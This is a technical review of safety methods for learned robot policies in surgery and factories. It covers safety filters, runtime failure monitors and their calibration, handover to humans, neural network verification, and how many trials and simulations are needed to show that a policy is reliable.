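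A simpler version skips the optimisation and simulates a fixed backup manoeuvre, such as braking in a straight line. If braking would still be safe after the policy's next command, the filter lets the command through. Otherwise, the robot brakes immediately. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that this can make the filter overly cautious, because it judges safety by the backup manoeuvre and not by what the policy would do. For example, a gripper that was about to curve safely round a post would have to stop if braking in a straight line after the next command would take it into the post.

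Planning filters usually stay as close as possible to one proposed movement. Many recent policies can propose several, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) describes a filter that stays close to all the proposals, weighted by the probability the policy assigns to each. When the first route is blocked, the filter should be able to choose the second instead of squeezing the arm past the obstacle.

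Reachability analysis computes in advance, for every state of the robot, whether some sequence of commands can still avoid the forbidden region, even under the worst disturbance allowed. The results are stored in a table, which the filter consults at run time. The table grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state. With 50 values for each quantity, a tool tip with three coordinates needs 125,000 entries, while a seven-joint arm, with an angle and a speed for each joint, needs about 6 × 10²³. A neural network can approximate the table, but the guarantee is lost because the network's answers are estimates.

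### When no command is safe

Two constraints can conflict even when each is reasonable on its own. Suppose the tool is in a narrow gap between two 10 mm no-go spheres, 1 mm from each, with γ = 2 and a possible error of 3 mm per second. By the earlier formula, it has to move away from each sphere at about 1.1 mm per second. But moving away from one sphere means moving toward the other, so the optimisation has no solution.

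Designers have to decide in advance what the robot does when the filter finds no safe option. The filter of Park and colleagues stops the arm. Agarwal's sends the policy's original command, so it provides no protection in this case. Agarwal acknowledges this and treats the system's results as experimental evidence instead of a guarantee.

Delay also reduces the margin. VLPSA updates its barrier function 40 times a second, and a hand moving at 1 metre per second covers 25 mm between updates. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a fast enough obstacle could require the arm to retreat faster than its joints can turn. No filter could prevent a collision in that case, although keeping the robot farther from people might avoid the situation.

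Tissue moves even when nobody touches it. If breathing shifts an artery back and forth by 10 mm every four seconds, its top speed is about 8 mm per second. In the first example, the filter would have to subtract that speed from the 15 mm per second it allowed. Once the tool was within about 5 mm of the zone and the artery was moving towards it at that speed, staying still would violate the condition, so the tool would have to back away. The instrument can also move the artery. When a gripper lifts tissue attached to the artery, the artery moves with it, but a zone fixed in the robot's coordinates stays where it was.

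Distance also doesn't measure how hard the tool presses on tissue it is allowed to touch. To limit force, a filter can define the barrier function h as the force limit minus the measured force. Suppose the limit is 1 newton and the tool already presses with 0.4. If the tissue resists with 0.2 newtons per millimetre and γ is 2, the tool may advance at 6 mm per second. If the tissue is really five times as stiff, the force still settles below the limit as long as the filter gets new readings very often. With readings 0.2 seconds apart, the tool advances 1.2 mm between readings and the force reaches 1.6 newtons. The guarantee therefore requires either a good estimate of stiffness or a fast force sensor near the tip. Contact can also push the arm away from the velocity the filter commanded, which is a problem for filters that only measure distance.

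When everything else fails, the robot usually stops, if necessary by a protective stop, but this is safe only if the situation allows it to wait. If a surgical robot stops while its instrument is holding a vessel or has a needle halfway through a stitch, breathing can move the tissue and tear it. In a factory, a welding torch that stops with its arc on can burn through the part, and an arm that stops while pressing someone's hand against a fixture keeps the hand trapped.

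For such moments, engineers have to specify another fallback for each phase of the task. The robot might follow the tissue with very little force, draw the needle back along its arc, or switch off the torch before stopping. A predictive filter has a similar problem, because halfway through a stitch there may be no terminal set to plan towards. It could instead prevent the stitch from starting until it has a safe plan for the whole stitch. That would require a model that predicts the tissue's behaviour for several seconds, whereas the network in SSP predicts only the instrument's motion.

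## Can the robot tell when its policy is about to fail?

A safety filter acts only on hazards that someone has specified, so it misses many failures. For example, a policy may close the gripper beside the thread, or continue a stitch after the needle falls out of the jaws. A runtime monitor is a program that checks the policy as it runs and raises an alarm when failure looks likely, so that the robot can stop, try to recover or hand over to a person. Alarms must come early enough to be useful, and false ones must be rare enough that people still respond.

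### Disagreement, distance and learned prediction

An ensemble is a set of policies trained on the same demonstrations from different random starting weights. Training pushes the policies towards similar commands in familiar situations but doesn't constrain them in unfamiliar ones, where their commands tend to differ more. A monitor can measure this difference.

Variance, the usual measure of scatter, is misleading when several movements are equally good. Suppose four proposals for a sideways movement are 20 mm to the left and four are 20 mm to the right. Their standard deviation is 20 mm, although the policies may have found two ways round an obstacle. Eight proposals spaced evenly between 14 mm left and 14 mm right have a standard deviation of only 9 mm, but they contain no clear plan. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore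 uses entropy, which depends on how many bins the proposals occupy and not on how far apart the bins are. With bins 4 mm wide, the entropy is 1 bit in the first case and 3 bits in the second. The method also draws many action chunks from a single policy, which avoids training several networks.

No measure of disagreement among policies can reveal a mistake they all share. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) trained five copies of a policy and used their disagreement to predict failures on a candy-picking task. The AUROC was 0.525, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. The copies tended to agree on the wrong movement.

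A second kind of monitor measures how far the current situation lies from the training data. It usually compares the network's internal features, the numbers it computes from an image before choosing a movement, because raw pixels change too easily. A common measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

where f is the list of current features, μ their average over the training data and Σ their covariance. The formula counts each deviation relative to its normal variation. If one feature normally varies by 2 units and another, unrelated one by 0.1, a deviation of 1 unit adds 0.25 to d² in the first case and 100 in the second.

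Unfamiliar situations don't always lead to failure, though, and a policy can fail in familiar ones. Römer and colleagues therefore raise an alarm only if both the distance and the entropy are too high. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) raises one if either a Mahalanobis distance or the mismatch between the overlapping parts of successive action chunks is too high.

Requiring both signals before raising an alarm gives fewer false alarms but misses more failures than accepting either one. Suppose each signal alone gives a false alarm in 5% of successful runs and misses 30% of failures, and the two are independent. Requiring both cuts false alarms to 0.25% but misses 51% of failures. Accepting either one misses only 9% of failures but gives false alarms in nearly 10% of successful runs. Real signals are seldom independent, so the actual differences would be smaller.

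The mismatch signal also takes time to build up. A policy may change its plan once without failing, so Seligmann and colleagues smooth the signal, giving each new value a weight of 10%. If the mismatch jumps to a higher level and stays there, the smoothed signal takes seven chunks to rise halfway to the new level.

The third kind of monitor learns to predict failure from examples. *SAFE* (2025) trained a small network on the internal features of VLAs during successful and failed runs. The paper reports an average AUROC of 0.78 on simulated tasks left out of training, compared with 0.74 for the best distance measure and 0.71 for scatter among ten sampled movements. This approach requires examples of failure, which are easy to collect in simulation but hardly possible to collect on patients.

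### Where to set the alarm

Each of these monitors produces a score, and the developer has to decide how high a score triggers the alarm. A method called conformal prediction sets this threshold from successful runs.

Suppose the developer records 99 successful runs, notes the highest score in each, and wants false alarms in at most 5% of successful runs. The threshold is the 95th smallest of the 99 scores. If another run succeeds under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5%. For n runs and a target α, the threshold's rank, counted from the smallest score, is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With fewer than 19 runs, no threshold can meet a 5% target.

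The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the developer might have recorded. For nine in ten of those sets, the long-run rate of false alarms will be between about 2% and 9%. Some methods, including *SAFE* and *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), also let the threshold vary during the run, because scores can rise and fall even in a successful run.

This calibration limits false alarms on similar successful runs, but it does not limit missed failures. A monitor that gave each run a random score would also meet the 5% target, but it would catch only 5% of failures. The limit on false alarms also may not hold when conditions change. If a new lamp raises every score, every successful run may set off the alarm.

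In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such thresholds meet their false-alarm target. They repeated an experiment on simulated tasks 14 times with different training data. Thresholds based on the highest score per run met the target in 57% to 71% of the repetitions on familiar tasks, roughly as expected from a bound that holds only on average. On new tasks, they met it in at most 21%.

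Their own method calibrates on failed runs as well. It looks for a threshold that keeps false alarms below one limit and the share of failures caught in time above another, both with 90% confidence. If the data can't support both limits, it returns no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 repetitions when the false-alarm limit was between 15% and 50%. The thresholds it did return always met both limits on familiar tasks. On new tasks, 40% to 86% of them met the false-alarm limit and 57% to 90% met the detection limit.

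Refusing to certify a weak monitor is useful, but the limits are loose. At the pace of Xiaomi's robot, which is 380 cycles per shift, a 15% false-alarm rate would interrupt the line up to 57 times per shift.

### An ensemble for suturing

*Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (Empleo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used an ensemble of four diffusion policies to push a needle into a phantom in a simulator. A scripted demonstrator with access to the exact positions of the needle and the entry point generated about 100 training demonstrations. At each decision, every policy proposed eight movements, and the robot executed the first four movements of the averaged proposal. Averaging is risky because the mean of two good routes may be a bad route.

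The uncertainty score is the largest absolute value in the covariance matrix of the ensemble's proposals. To calibrate the out-of-distribution test, the researchers ran the ensemble in familiar scenes and fitted a normal distribution to its scores. During use, a likelihood-ratio test checks whether a new score is plausible under that distribution, at the 5% significance level. If it isn't, the system is meant to release control to the surgeon. As a second safeguard, a control barrier function keeps the needle tip inside an ellipsoid around the wound.

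A 5% false-alarm limit at each decision is much less strict than a 5% limit per run. If each of 20 decisions had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of runs would contain at least one. Successive scores are related, so the real figure is probably lower, but the paper doesn't report it.

| Change during the test | Runs | Response of the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Needle dropped | 12 | Alarm after a delay |
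| Camera at a poor angle | 8 | Alarm for much of the run |
| Phantom moved before insertion | 9 | Alarm only for some movements |
| Phantom moved after insertion | 27 | Alarm around step 70 |

The result in the third row is partly good. Many of the new phantom positions resembled starting positions in the training data, and the policy corrected its approach without help.

The dropped needle is more worrying. In the run that Empleo and colleagues illustrate, the needle fell at step 8 and the alarm came at step 30, so the robot spent 22 steps trying to insert a needle it no longer held. They suggest that the phantom or the instrument hid most of the needle, so the image changed little when it fell. A grip-force sensor might have detected the loss sooner.

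The paper gives no detection rate. In its plots, the test is applied to the highest score among all 12 runs at each step, so an alarm may come from just one of them. A surgeon would have only one run to go by. The handover is also untested, because the researchers let the policy continue after each alarm to see what it would do.

### How early can a monitor catch a VLA's failures?

VLA-TuG, a monitor by Podolinsky and colleagues, uses the internal features of a VLA, as *SAFE* does, but it trains only on the part of a failed run before the failure. *SAFE* labels every step of a failed run as a failure, so it may learn what a dropped bowl looks like instead of what comes before the drop.

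The comparison counts an alarm as a success only if it comes no later than the failure. The score is the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect monitor would score 100%, and one that raised alarms at random would score roughly 20%.

| Test | VLA-TuG | *SAFE* (version with memory) | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, simulated | 68 | 65 | 70 |
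| New tasks | 40 | 40 | 31 |
| New combinations of skill and object | 47 | 41 | 22 |
| New skills | 39 | 30 | 16 |
| Familiar tasks, real robot | 48 | 45 | 43 |
| New task, real robot | 26 | 25 | 20 |

The distance measure is as good as the learned monitors on familiar tasks but much worse on new skills, probably because it rates everything about a new skill as unfamiliar. VLA-TuG keeps more of its accuracy on new skills. On new tasks with a real robot, however, all three are only about as accurate as random alarms. This result is uncertain because the real-robot test covered only eight tasks, but it is the most relevant one for a factory introducing a new product.

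VLA-TuG adds about 0.1 milliseconds per decision and also predicts the type of failure, such as a missed grasp. Podolinsky and colleagues showed a robot pausing and correcting its course after an alarm, but they did not measure how often this works. The failure times in their data come from a language model that processed the videos, so an error of a second or two could make a late alarm count as early.

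### TAIL-Safe and its recovery step

Ahmed and Begum went further and let the monitor correct the robot. TAIL-Safe scores each situation and proposed command on three criteria:

- visibility, or how well the target stays within the wrist camera's view
- recognisability, or how closely the image features resemble those in the demonstrations
- graspability, or how closely the gripper's next pose matches a good grasp

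A small network weights the criteria according to the phase of the task, because the gripper always blocks the camera's view when it grasps. In one test with equal weights, the monitor rejected all 152 successful runs.

The current safety margin is the weighted sum minus a threshold. A second network, the Q-function, estimates the lowest margin in the rest of the run. If the coming margins are 0.5, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3, the target value at the first step is about −0.1, so the network learns to give a warning two steps before the margin turns negative.

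To train it without breaking anything, Ahmed and Begum built a digital twin, a simulated copy of the workspace. They took 100 photographs in five minutes, and software reconstructed the scene in another 15. In the twin, they moved objects by up to 5 cm, turned them by up to 30 degrees and added noise to the commands. This produced about 500 runs per task, and about 40% of them failed.

When Q is negative for the policy's command, the software changes the command by a small step in the direction that raises Q fastest. It repeats this until Q is no longer negative, which takes two or three steps on average. If Q is still negative after ten steps, the software halts. This method works only if Q has a clear slope, so training includes a term that makes Q highest at commands from successful runs and lower further away.

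The paper reports that on a real Franka arm, the unaided policy picked up the right candy in 25% of 50 runs, although that would be 12.5 runs. It completed a pick-and-place task in 20% of runs. With TAIL-Safe, the arm succeeded in all 50 runs of each task. A true failure rate of about 6% could still produce 50 successes in 50 runs, but the improvement is far too large to be chance.

The conditions were narrow, with rigid objects on a table and the same range of movement in training and testing. Beyond that range, the predictions became unreliable. The twin was also somewhat optimistic, showing 8% of real grasp failures as successes. "Safe" here means that the robot is likely to complete the task, so none of the three criteria would prevent the arm from knocking over something else along the way.

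The warning time is unclear. The paper's main text gives 8.2 control steps, or 410 milliseconds, which fits a robot that receives 20 commands a second, but its appendix gives 23 milliseconds. The project page by Ahmed and Begum repeats the 23-millisecond figure as a warning time but also lists it in a table as latency, so it may be a computing delay. A warning of 23 milliseconds would be shorter than the camera's delay of 43 milliseconds.

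### Spotting danger is easier than choosing a way out

TAIL-Safe's recovery step relies on a learned score to compare commands, which is harder than recognising a bad situation. In Ahmed and Begum's own comparison, a similar network without the special training detected unsafe cases with an AUROC of 0.987, but following its gradient repaired only 7% of the commands, as measured by TAIL-Safe's Q-function.

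*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) studied this problem in simulation. At each decision, the policy π0.5 proposed 16 action chunks, and learned critics estimated each chunk's chance of breaking a limit on contact force, tilt or the movement of other objects. The critics that received the proposed chunk as an input detected danger with an AUROC of 0.778 to 0.864. But when Bolla compared only the 16 proposals at a single decision, the AUROC fell to between 0.551 and 0.560, barely better than guessing.

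Both results can be true because the first mixes many situations. Most proposals are risky when the gripper is beside a tall glass, and most are harmless in open space. A critic can separate these situations without distinguishing one proposal from another. A critic that never received the proposals also scored 0.864.

The training data may be part of the problem, since only 1,641 of the 46,202 decisions included both safe and unsafe proposals, and a critic can learn to choose only from those. The result comes from a paper by a single author, Bolla, and covers critics trained on one policy, so better training may improve it.

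Exact predictions made π0.5 safer in simulation. Bolla copied the simulator's state and tried out the proposed actions there, which raised the share of runs without a violation from 70.5% to 94.0% on a set of long tasks. Task completion fell from 88% to 83%, but the share of runs that were both complete and safe rose from 62% to 81.5%. The check was far too slow for a real robot. It took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds when the first proposal was safe and 5 to 8 seconds when it wasn't, while the robot needed a new decision every quarter of a second.

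The simulator would need accurate object positions even with faster computers. A typical error of about 3 mm eliminated 70% of the safety gain on one set of tasks and 34% on another. Soft tissue would be even harder to simulate, because the simulator would need more than its position.

Much of the benefit came from two simple escape movements. If the first proposal was unsafe, the robot could lift its gripper by about 2 cm, either straight up or away from the nearest object. Using just these movements whenever the simulator predicted they would help gave a safety rate within 1 to 4 percentage points of the full method's. A few well-tested escape movements may therefore be more useful than a critic that ranks the policy's own proposals, though lifting is a poor escape for an instrument that is holding tissue.

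### Handing over to a person

If the monitor can't select a better movement, a person may have to. An instrument moving at 50 mm per second travels 1 mm during a 20-millisecond warning and about 20 mm during a 410-millisecond one. If a person takes one second to react, the instrument travels 50 mm in that time, so neither warning is long enough for a surgeon to prevent the failure without help.

The robot therefore has to stop or slow down by itself before the person takes over. If it can brake at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 50 milliseconds and 1.25 mm to stop. With a 410-millisecond warning, it can stop well before the failure. With a 20-millisecond warning, the instrument is still moving at 30 mm per second when the failure occurs.

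One second is also optimistic for someone who has been watching rather than steering. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, reviewed 129 studies of drivers taking over from automated cars and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. At 50 mm per second, that is 135 mm of travel. Surgeons at a console may be faster or slower, but they too have to work out what the machine was doing before they can correct it.

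People are also poor at watching for rare events. In Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), volunteers watched a pointer tick round a dial for two hours and had to report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half-hour. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers perform a simulated flight task while automation monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers overlooked far more of the automation's failures when it was consistently reliable than when its reliability varied. They did well when watching the gauges was their only job, which suggests that a surgeon supervising one robot may notice failures more reliably than a technician looking after ten.

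An alarm relieves people of constant watching only if they trust it. Suppose a factory robot fails in 4% of its 380 cycles per shift, and its monitor catches 80% of failures but raises false alarms on 5% of successful cycles. Each shift will have about 12 genuine alarms and 18 false ones. If the policy improves until it fails once in 1,000 cycles, the monitor will still raise about 19 false alarms per shift, but a genuine one only about every third shift. A technician who has dismissed 60 false alarms in a row is likely to dismiss the next alarm too. The false-alarm target therefore has to become stricter as the policy improves, which usually means missing more failures.

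Some alarms may not need a person. Bolla examined 106 decisions where all 16 of π0.5's proposals were unsafe, and found that briefly holding the arm still and then querying the policy again produced at least one safe proposal 66% of the time. A factory robot could try this before calling anyone, as long as something more reliable than the learned critics checks the new proposals. A surgical robot could do the same only in phases where a pause would not harm the tissue.

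## How much can proof and testing establish before deployment?

A developer can check how a policy will behave before deployment by proving properties of it or by running many trials. A proof covers every input in a stated range, but current tools handle only small networks and requirements that can be written as formulas. Trials work with any policy, but it takes thousands of trials to rule out rare failures.

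### Passing a range through a network

Neural network verification starts with a set of permitted inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. The software tries either to find a permitted input that leads to a forbidden output or to prove that none exists. There are too many inputs to try one by one, so it computes with whole ranges of them.

Suppose a tiny network receives the gap x to an obstacle and outputs the speed 2·ReLU(x − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If x is between 0.5 and 2, then x − 1 is between −0.5 and 1, the ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and the speed is between 0 and 2. This calculation proves a speed limit of 2 for every gap in that range.

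The output range that verification software computes for a network is often wider than the true range. If x lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), the output is always 0. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as unrelated, so it computes a lower bound of 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 and an upper bound of 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2. This extra width can grow with each layer of a deep network. If it doubled at every layer, ten layers would multiply it by about 1,000, and the software could no longer prove that the outputs stay within certain limits, even when they do.

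Better tools keep each intermediate result as a formula in x. When x is between 0.9 and 1.1, ReLU(x) equals x, so the difference is x − x = 0. This is harder when the range includes the kink at zero. If x is between −1 and 1, a tool can bound ReLU(x) between the lines 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, which gives a difference between −0.5 and 0.5. If the tool then splits the range at zero, it gets exactly 0 on both halves.

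This combination of linear bounds and splitting is the core of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 contest for verification tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). But each ReLU whose input range includes zero may need its own split, so 50 of them could produce 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a million billion.

Even a finished proof usually applies to an idealised network. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while a computer rounds every result. This rounding matters only when an output is extremely close to the limit, so a small safety margin should cover it.

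### How large a policy can be verified?

The number of parameters is a poor measure of what a proof achieves. The 2026 competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its test cases let only one pixel vary. The networks that certify control systems had 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

Results for robot policies are similarly small in scale. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) split a policy into a large network that interprets images and instructions and a small one that picks the final movement. They verified only the small one, which has two layers of 32 units, or about 2,000 parameters. Xiaomi's VLA has more than two million times as many. The robots were mobile bases, not arms. Corsi and colleagues describe policies such as π0 as far beyond existing verification tools, so a proof for a complete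 VLA that controls an arm is unrealistic for now.

### Verifying the whole loop

A limit on each command doesn't establish where a hundred commands will take the arm. To establish that, the software has to start with a set of possible states, compute the set of commands the policy could give, use a model of the robot to compute the set of possible next states, and repeat the process from there. If no set of states overlaps a forbidden region, the robot is safe for the number of steps computed, provided the model is right.

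Overestimates from range arithmetic also build up over repeated commands. Suppose the arm's tip is up to 1 mm off its path, and each command halves the deviation x by adding −0.5x. After ten commands, the tip is at most 0.001 mm off. But if the verification software treats the deviation and the correction as unrelated, it adds a range of ±0.5 mm to one of ±1 mm and gets ±1.5 mm after one command and ±58 mm after ten. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early methods for closed loops often had large errors of this kind.

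With a Lyapunov function, engineers can analyze a robot's stability without tracing its motion step by step. The function assigns every state a number V, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step from every state in the region where V is below some value c, the robot can't leave that region, and under mild conditions it settles at the goal. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the robot settles at the goal.

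For example, suppose the deviation after each step is the square of the previous deviation divided by 10 mm. If V is the squared deviation, it falls whenever the deviation is below 10 mm. Over the next three steps, a tip that starts 5 mm off will be 2.5, 0.6 and 0.04 mm off, while one that starts 12 mm off will be 14, 21 and 43 mm off. The certificate therefore covers only deviations below 10 mm.

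Finding a suitable Lyapunov function V by hand is difficult for a real robot, so researchers train a network to represent it. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) train the controller and V together, then use an extended version of α,β-CROWN to check that V falls throughout the region. This check is essential because training tests only a sample of states.

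Some certificates do not cover the area immediately around the goal. There, the Lyapunov function V hardly changes from one moment to the next, and a verification tool that allows for small numerical errors may be unable to tell a slight decrease from no decrease. According to *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025), one earlier approach's guarantee of settling applies only outside a neighbourhood of the goal. Inside it, the robot may keep moving slightly around the goal, which is harmless if the neighbourhood is 0.1 mm wide but not if it is 5 mm.

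The size of the system is the bigger obstacle. Describing the state of a seven-joint arm takes 14 numbers, compared with six for one of the competition's stability benchmarks, a drone that moves in a vertical plane. As with the reachability tables described earlier, the computation can grow exponentially with each added number. Good tools avoid much of this growth, but *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) still names high-dimensional systems as a significant challenge.

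The drone benchmark also replaces the equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them. A proof for that network carries over to the drone only if someone also bounds the approximation error. Even a proof that a system settles does not show that it is safe, because a needle can settle in the wrong tissue.

### Why images and contact resist specification

To verify a policy that works from camera images, an engineer would have to define the set of all images that show, say, an artery to the left of the instrument, and nobody has a formula for that set. Engineers can define small changes to one particular image, such as every pixel becoming slightly lighter or darker, but these don't cover ordinary events like a bump to the camera. A bump that shifts the view by one pixel may turn every pixel along a sharp black-and-white edge from black to white or from white to black,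 although the scene is the same.

One way to make a camera-based controller easier to verify is to put a second network in front of it that generates images from a few numbers. A competition benchmark does this for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The generator turns the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers describing the surroundings into an image, and the controller turns the image into a steering command. The verifier then has to vary only four inputs instead of every pixel. The proof covers only images the generator can produce, so a surgical version would cover blood or smoke only if the generator could draw them realistically.

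Contact causes a different problem, because a proof about force needs a range of tissue stiffness and must hold for the worst case in that range. In the earlier example with a limit of 1 newton, the instrument could then press only 1 mm deep, even into soft tissue, and a gripper may need more than that to take hold. If the engineer makes the task possible by excluding the stiffest tissue from the range, the guarantee no longer covers patients with stiff scar tissue.

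The equations also change abruptly when surfaces touch, slip or separate. With ten possible contact points between the arm and its surroundings, there are already 1,024 combinations of touching and not touching, each with its own equations.

### How many trials are enough?

Trials can test a policy without a mathematical description of images or tissue. Suppose a policy succeeds with probability p in every run, independently of the other runs. The chance of eight successes in eight runs is p⁸, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.69. SRT-H succeeded in all eight of its gallbladder operations, so under these assumptions we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate is above about 69% in the conditions tested.

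By the same reasoning, the number of failure-free runs needed to rule out a given failure rate is roughly 3 divided by that rate.

| Show that failures are rarer than | Failure-free runs needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |

A single failure during testing raises the third figure, 2,995, to about 4,700. A factory robot running 380 cycles per shift could complete 2,995 cycles in eight shifts, but a surgical robot would have to perform 2,995 operations.

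Testing before deployment cannot show that a continuously operating robot has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, roughly the reliability that standards require of safety functions. Showing this would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure, which is 342 years for one robot or about four months of round-the-clock operation for a thousand.

These figures assume that every run has the same chance of failure and that runs don't influence one another. Robot trials often violate both assumptions. Suppose a team does 3,000 clean runs on 30 phantoms, 100 on each, and whether the policy fails depends entirely on the phantom's shape. The team has then tested only 30 cases, and almost one shape in ten could still make the policy fail every time. Testing 300 phantoms ten times each would be far more informative. The hourly figure also assumes a constant failure rate,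 but the rate will change if grippers wear or a camera drifts.

Selecting the best of several policies also invalidates the calculation. If a team tests 20 versions eight times each, and each version has a 70% chance of succeeding on any run, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will succeed on all eight. The team has to test the chosen version again on new runs. Strictly, it also has to restart the count after every retraining, since the new network is a different policy.

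Confidence intervals from a test apply only to the conditions that were tested. If a robot arm is tested for three million hours on the day shift, the results don't show how it will behave under the lamps used on the night shift.

### Searching for rare failures in simulation

Simulators can run thousands of trials in parallel without harming anyone, and they can concentrate on dangerous cases. If a policy fails in one scene in a million, random simulation needs about a million runs to find one failure. A search program can instead record how close the instrument came to the no-go zone, vary the scene slightly, and keep the changes that bring the instrument closer.

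Search finds failures but doesn't measure how often they would occur. To estimate that, a team can simulate difficult conditions more often than they occur in practice, then weight the results by their real frequency. Suppose heavy bleeding with a displaced camera occurs in one operation in 10,000, and the policy fails in 20 of 1,000 simulations of it. This combination then adds two failures per million operations. The estimate is proportional to the one-in-10,000 figure, which must come from hospital records.

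A search for failures that finds none proves little, because it may have missed the conditions that cause them. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) likewise notes that conclusions from simulation-based testing in general depend on how well the sampled conditions represent actual use.

Surgery has a particular need for simulated cases. NVIDIA's *Developing Healthcare Robotics with GPU-Native Medical Physics Simulation* argues that rare anatomies and complications matter most for safety but are too uncommon to be well represented in real data. NVIDIA sells the hardware for such simulations, but the argument is sound. A simulator could, for example, generate thousands of gallbladders like those the SRT-H researchers excluded for their unusual anatomy. Developers would still need to check that the simulated tissue tears where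 real tissue does.

### Digital operating rooms at Johns Hopkins

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University have applied this idea to whole rooms. Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026) reports a November talk by Mathias Unberath, a computer scientist at the university. His team had a humanoid robot clear away bottles and other objects after a procedure, first in many variations of a digital room and then in a physical mock-up. Unberath argued that hospitals need different evidence for more autonomous machines. He said a machine that follows a fixed plan mainly has to be accurate and repeatable, while one that chooses its own movements also needs testing across the anatomies, rooms and situations it will encounter.

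*TwinOR* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Unberath's group builds virtual operating rooms. Someone films the empty room for about 20 minutes, and software takes 40 to 50 hours to reconstruct it in three dimensions. Four wall-mounted stereo cameras then record how people and equipment move during a procedure. The geometry of two rooms was accurate to 14 and 23 mm on average, but the estimated positions of moving equipment were off by about 9 cm. The system can help test whether a robot bumps into a trolley, but it can't test whether a needle goes through the right layer of tissue because it doesn't model small instruments or soft tissue.

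*ActOR* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, tests a humanoid on the clearing task. A language model plans the work and calls ready-made skills, such as walking to an object or grasping it, so the system is not one end-to-end policy. It completed 50 of 60 trials in two simulated rooms. The researchers then added a fault to every trial.

| Fault | Trials completed |
|---|---|
| Robot stops 1–2 m short of its target | 15 of 24 |
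| Object moves by at least 0.5 m unnoticed | 11 of 18 |
| First grasp misses by 5–8 cm | 5 of 18 |

Without the ability to retry and replan, the robot completed only 5 of the 60 trials with faults. Collecting these figures on a physical humanoid would have been slow and might have damaged it.

The physical robot then put a bottle in a bin in 14 of 20 trials. The simulated tasks included longer jobs with several objects, so a robot that matched its simulation might have done better on this simpler task, although the success rates look similar. The causes of failure also differed. In five of the six physical failures, the vision model missed or misidentified the bottle. In a simulated test that also hid objects from the robot's own camera at the start, perception caused only 1 failure in 60 trials. The simulated images may have been easier to interpret than real ones, which would make the simulation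 a better test of the robot's planning than of its vision.

### Do simulated results predict real ones?

The best evidence for surgery comes from simulators like the one in *SafeDojo*, in which a neural network predicts video of what the robot's movements would do. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared real and simulated trials of six policies on four suturing tasks. The real trials, ten per task, used a da Vinci research robot, and the simulated trials began from the same starting images. A second network judged whether each simulated attempt had succeeded. *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams* (Gamazo Tejero, Zbinden and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a faster simulator that runs in real time.

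The table shows the correlation between simulated and real success rates, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

| | Slower simulator (2025) | Real-time simulator (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the needle | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Pushing it through | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Handing it over | 0.66 | −0.39 |
| Tying a knot | 0.73 | −0.24 |
| All tasks together | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Average error in success rate | 15 points too high | 12 points too low |

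With only six policies per task, a correlation must exceed about 0.8 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and none of the single-task correlations does. The negative values may therefore be noise, but a flaw in the faster simulator is also a plausible cause. Gamazo Tejero and colleagues found that it sometimes generates a made-up shape for the thread where the thread crosses itself. The combined figures are stronger evidence, although they partly reflect that some tasks are harder than others both in simulation and in reality.

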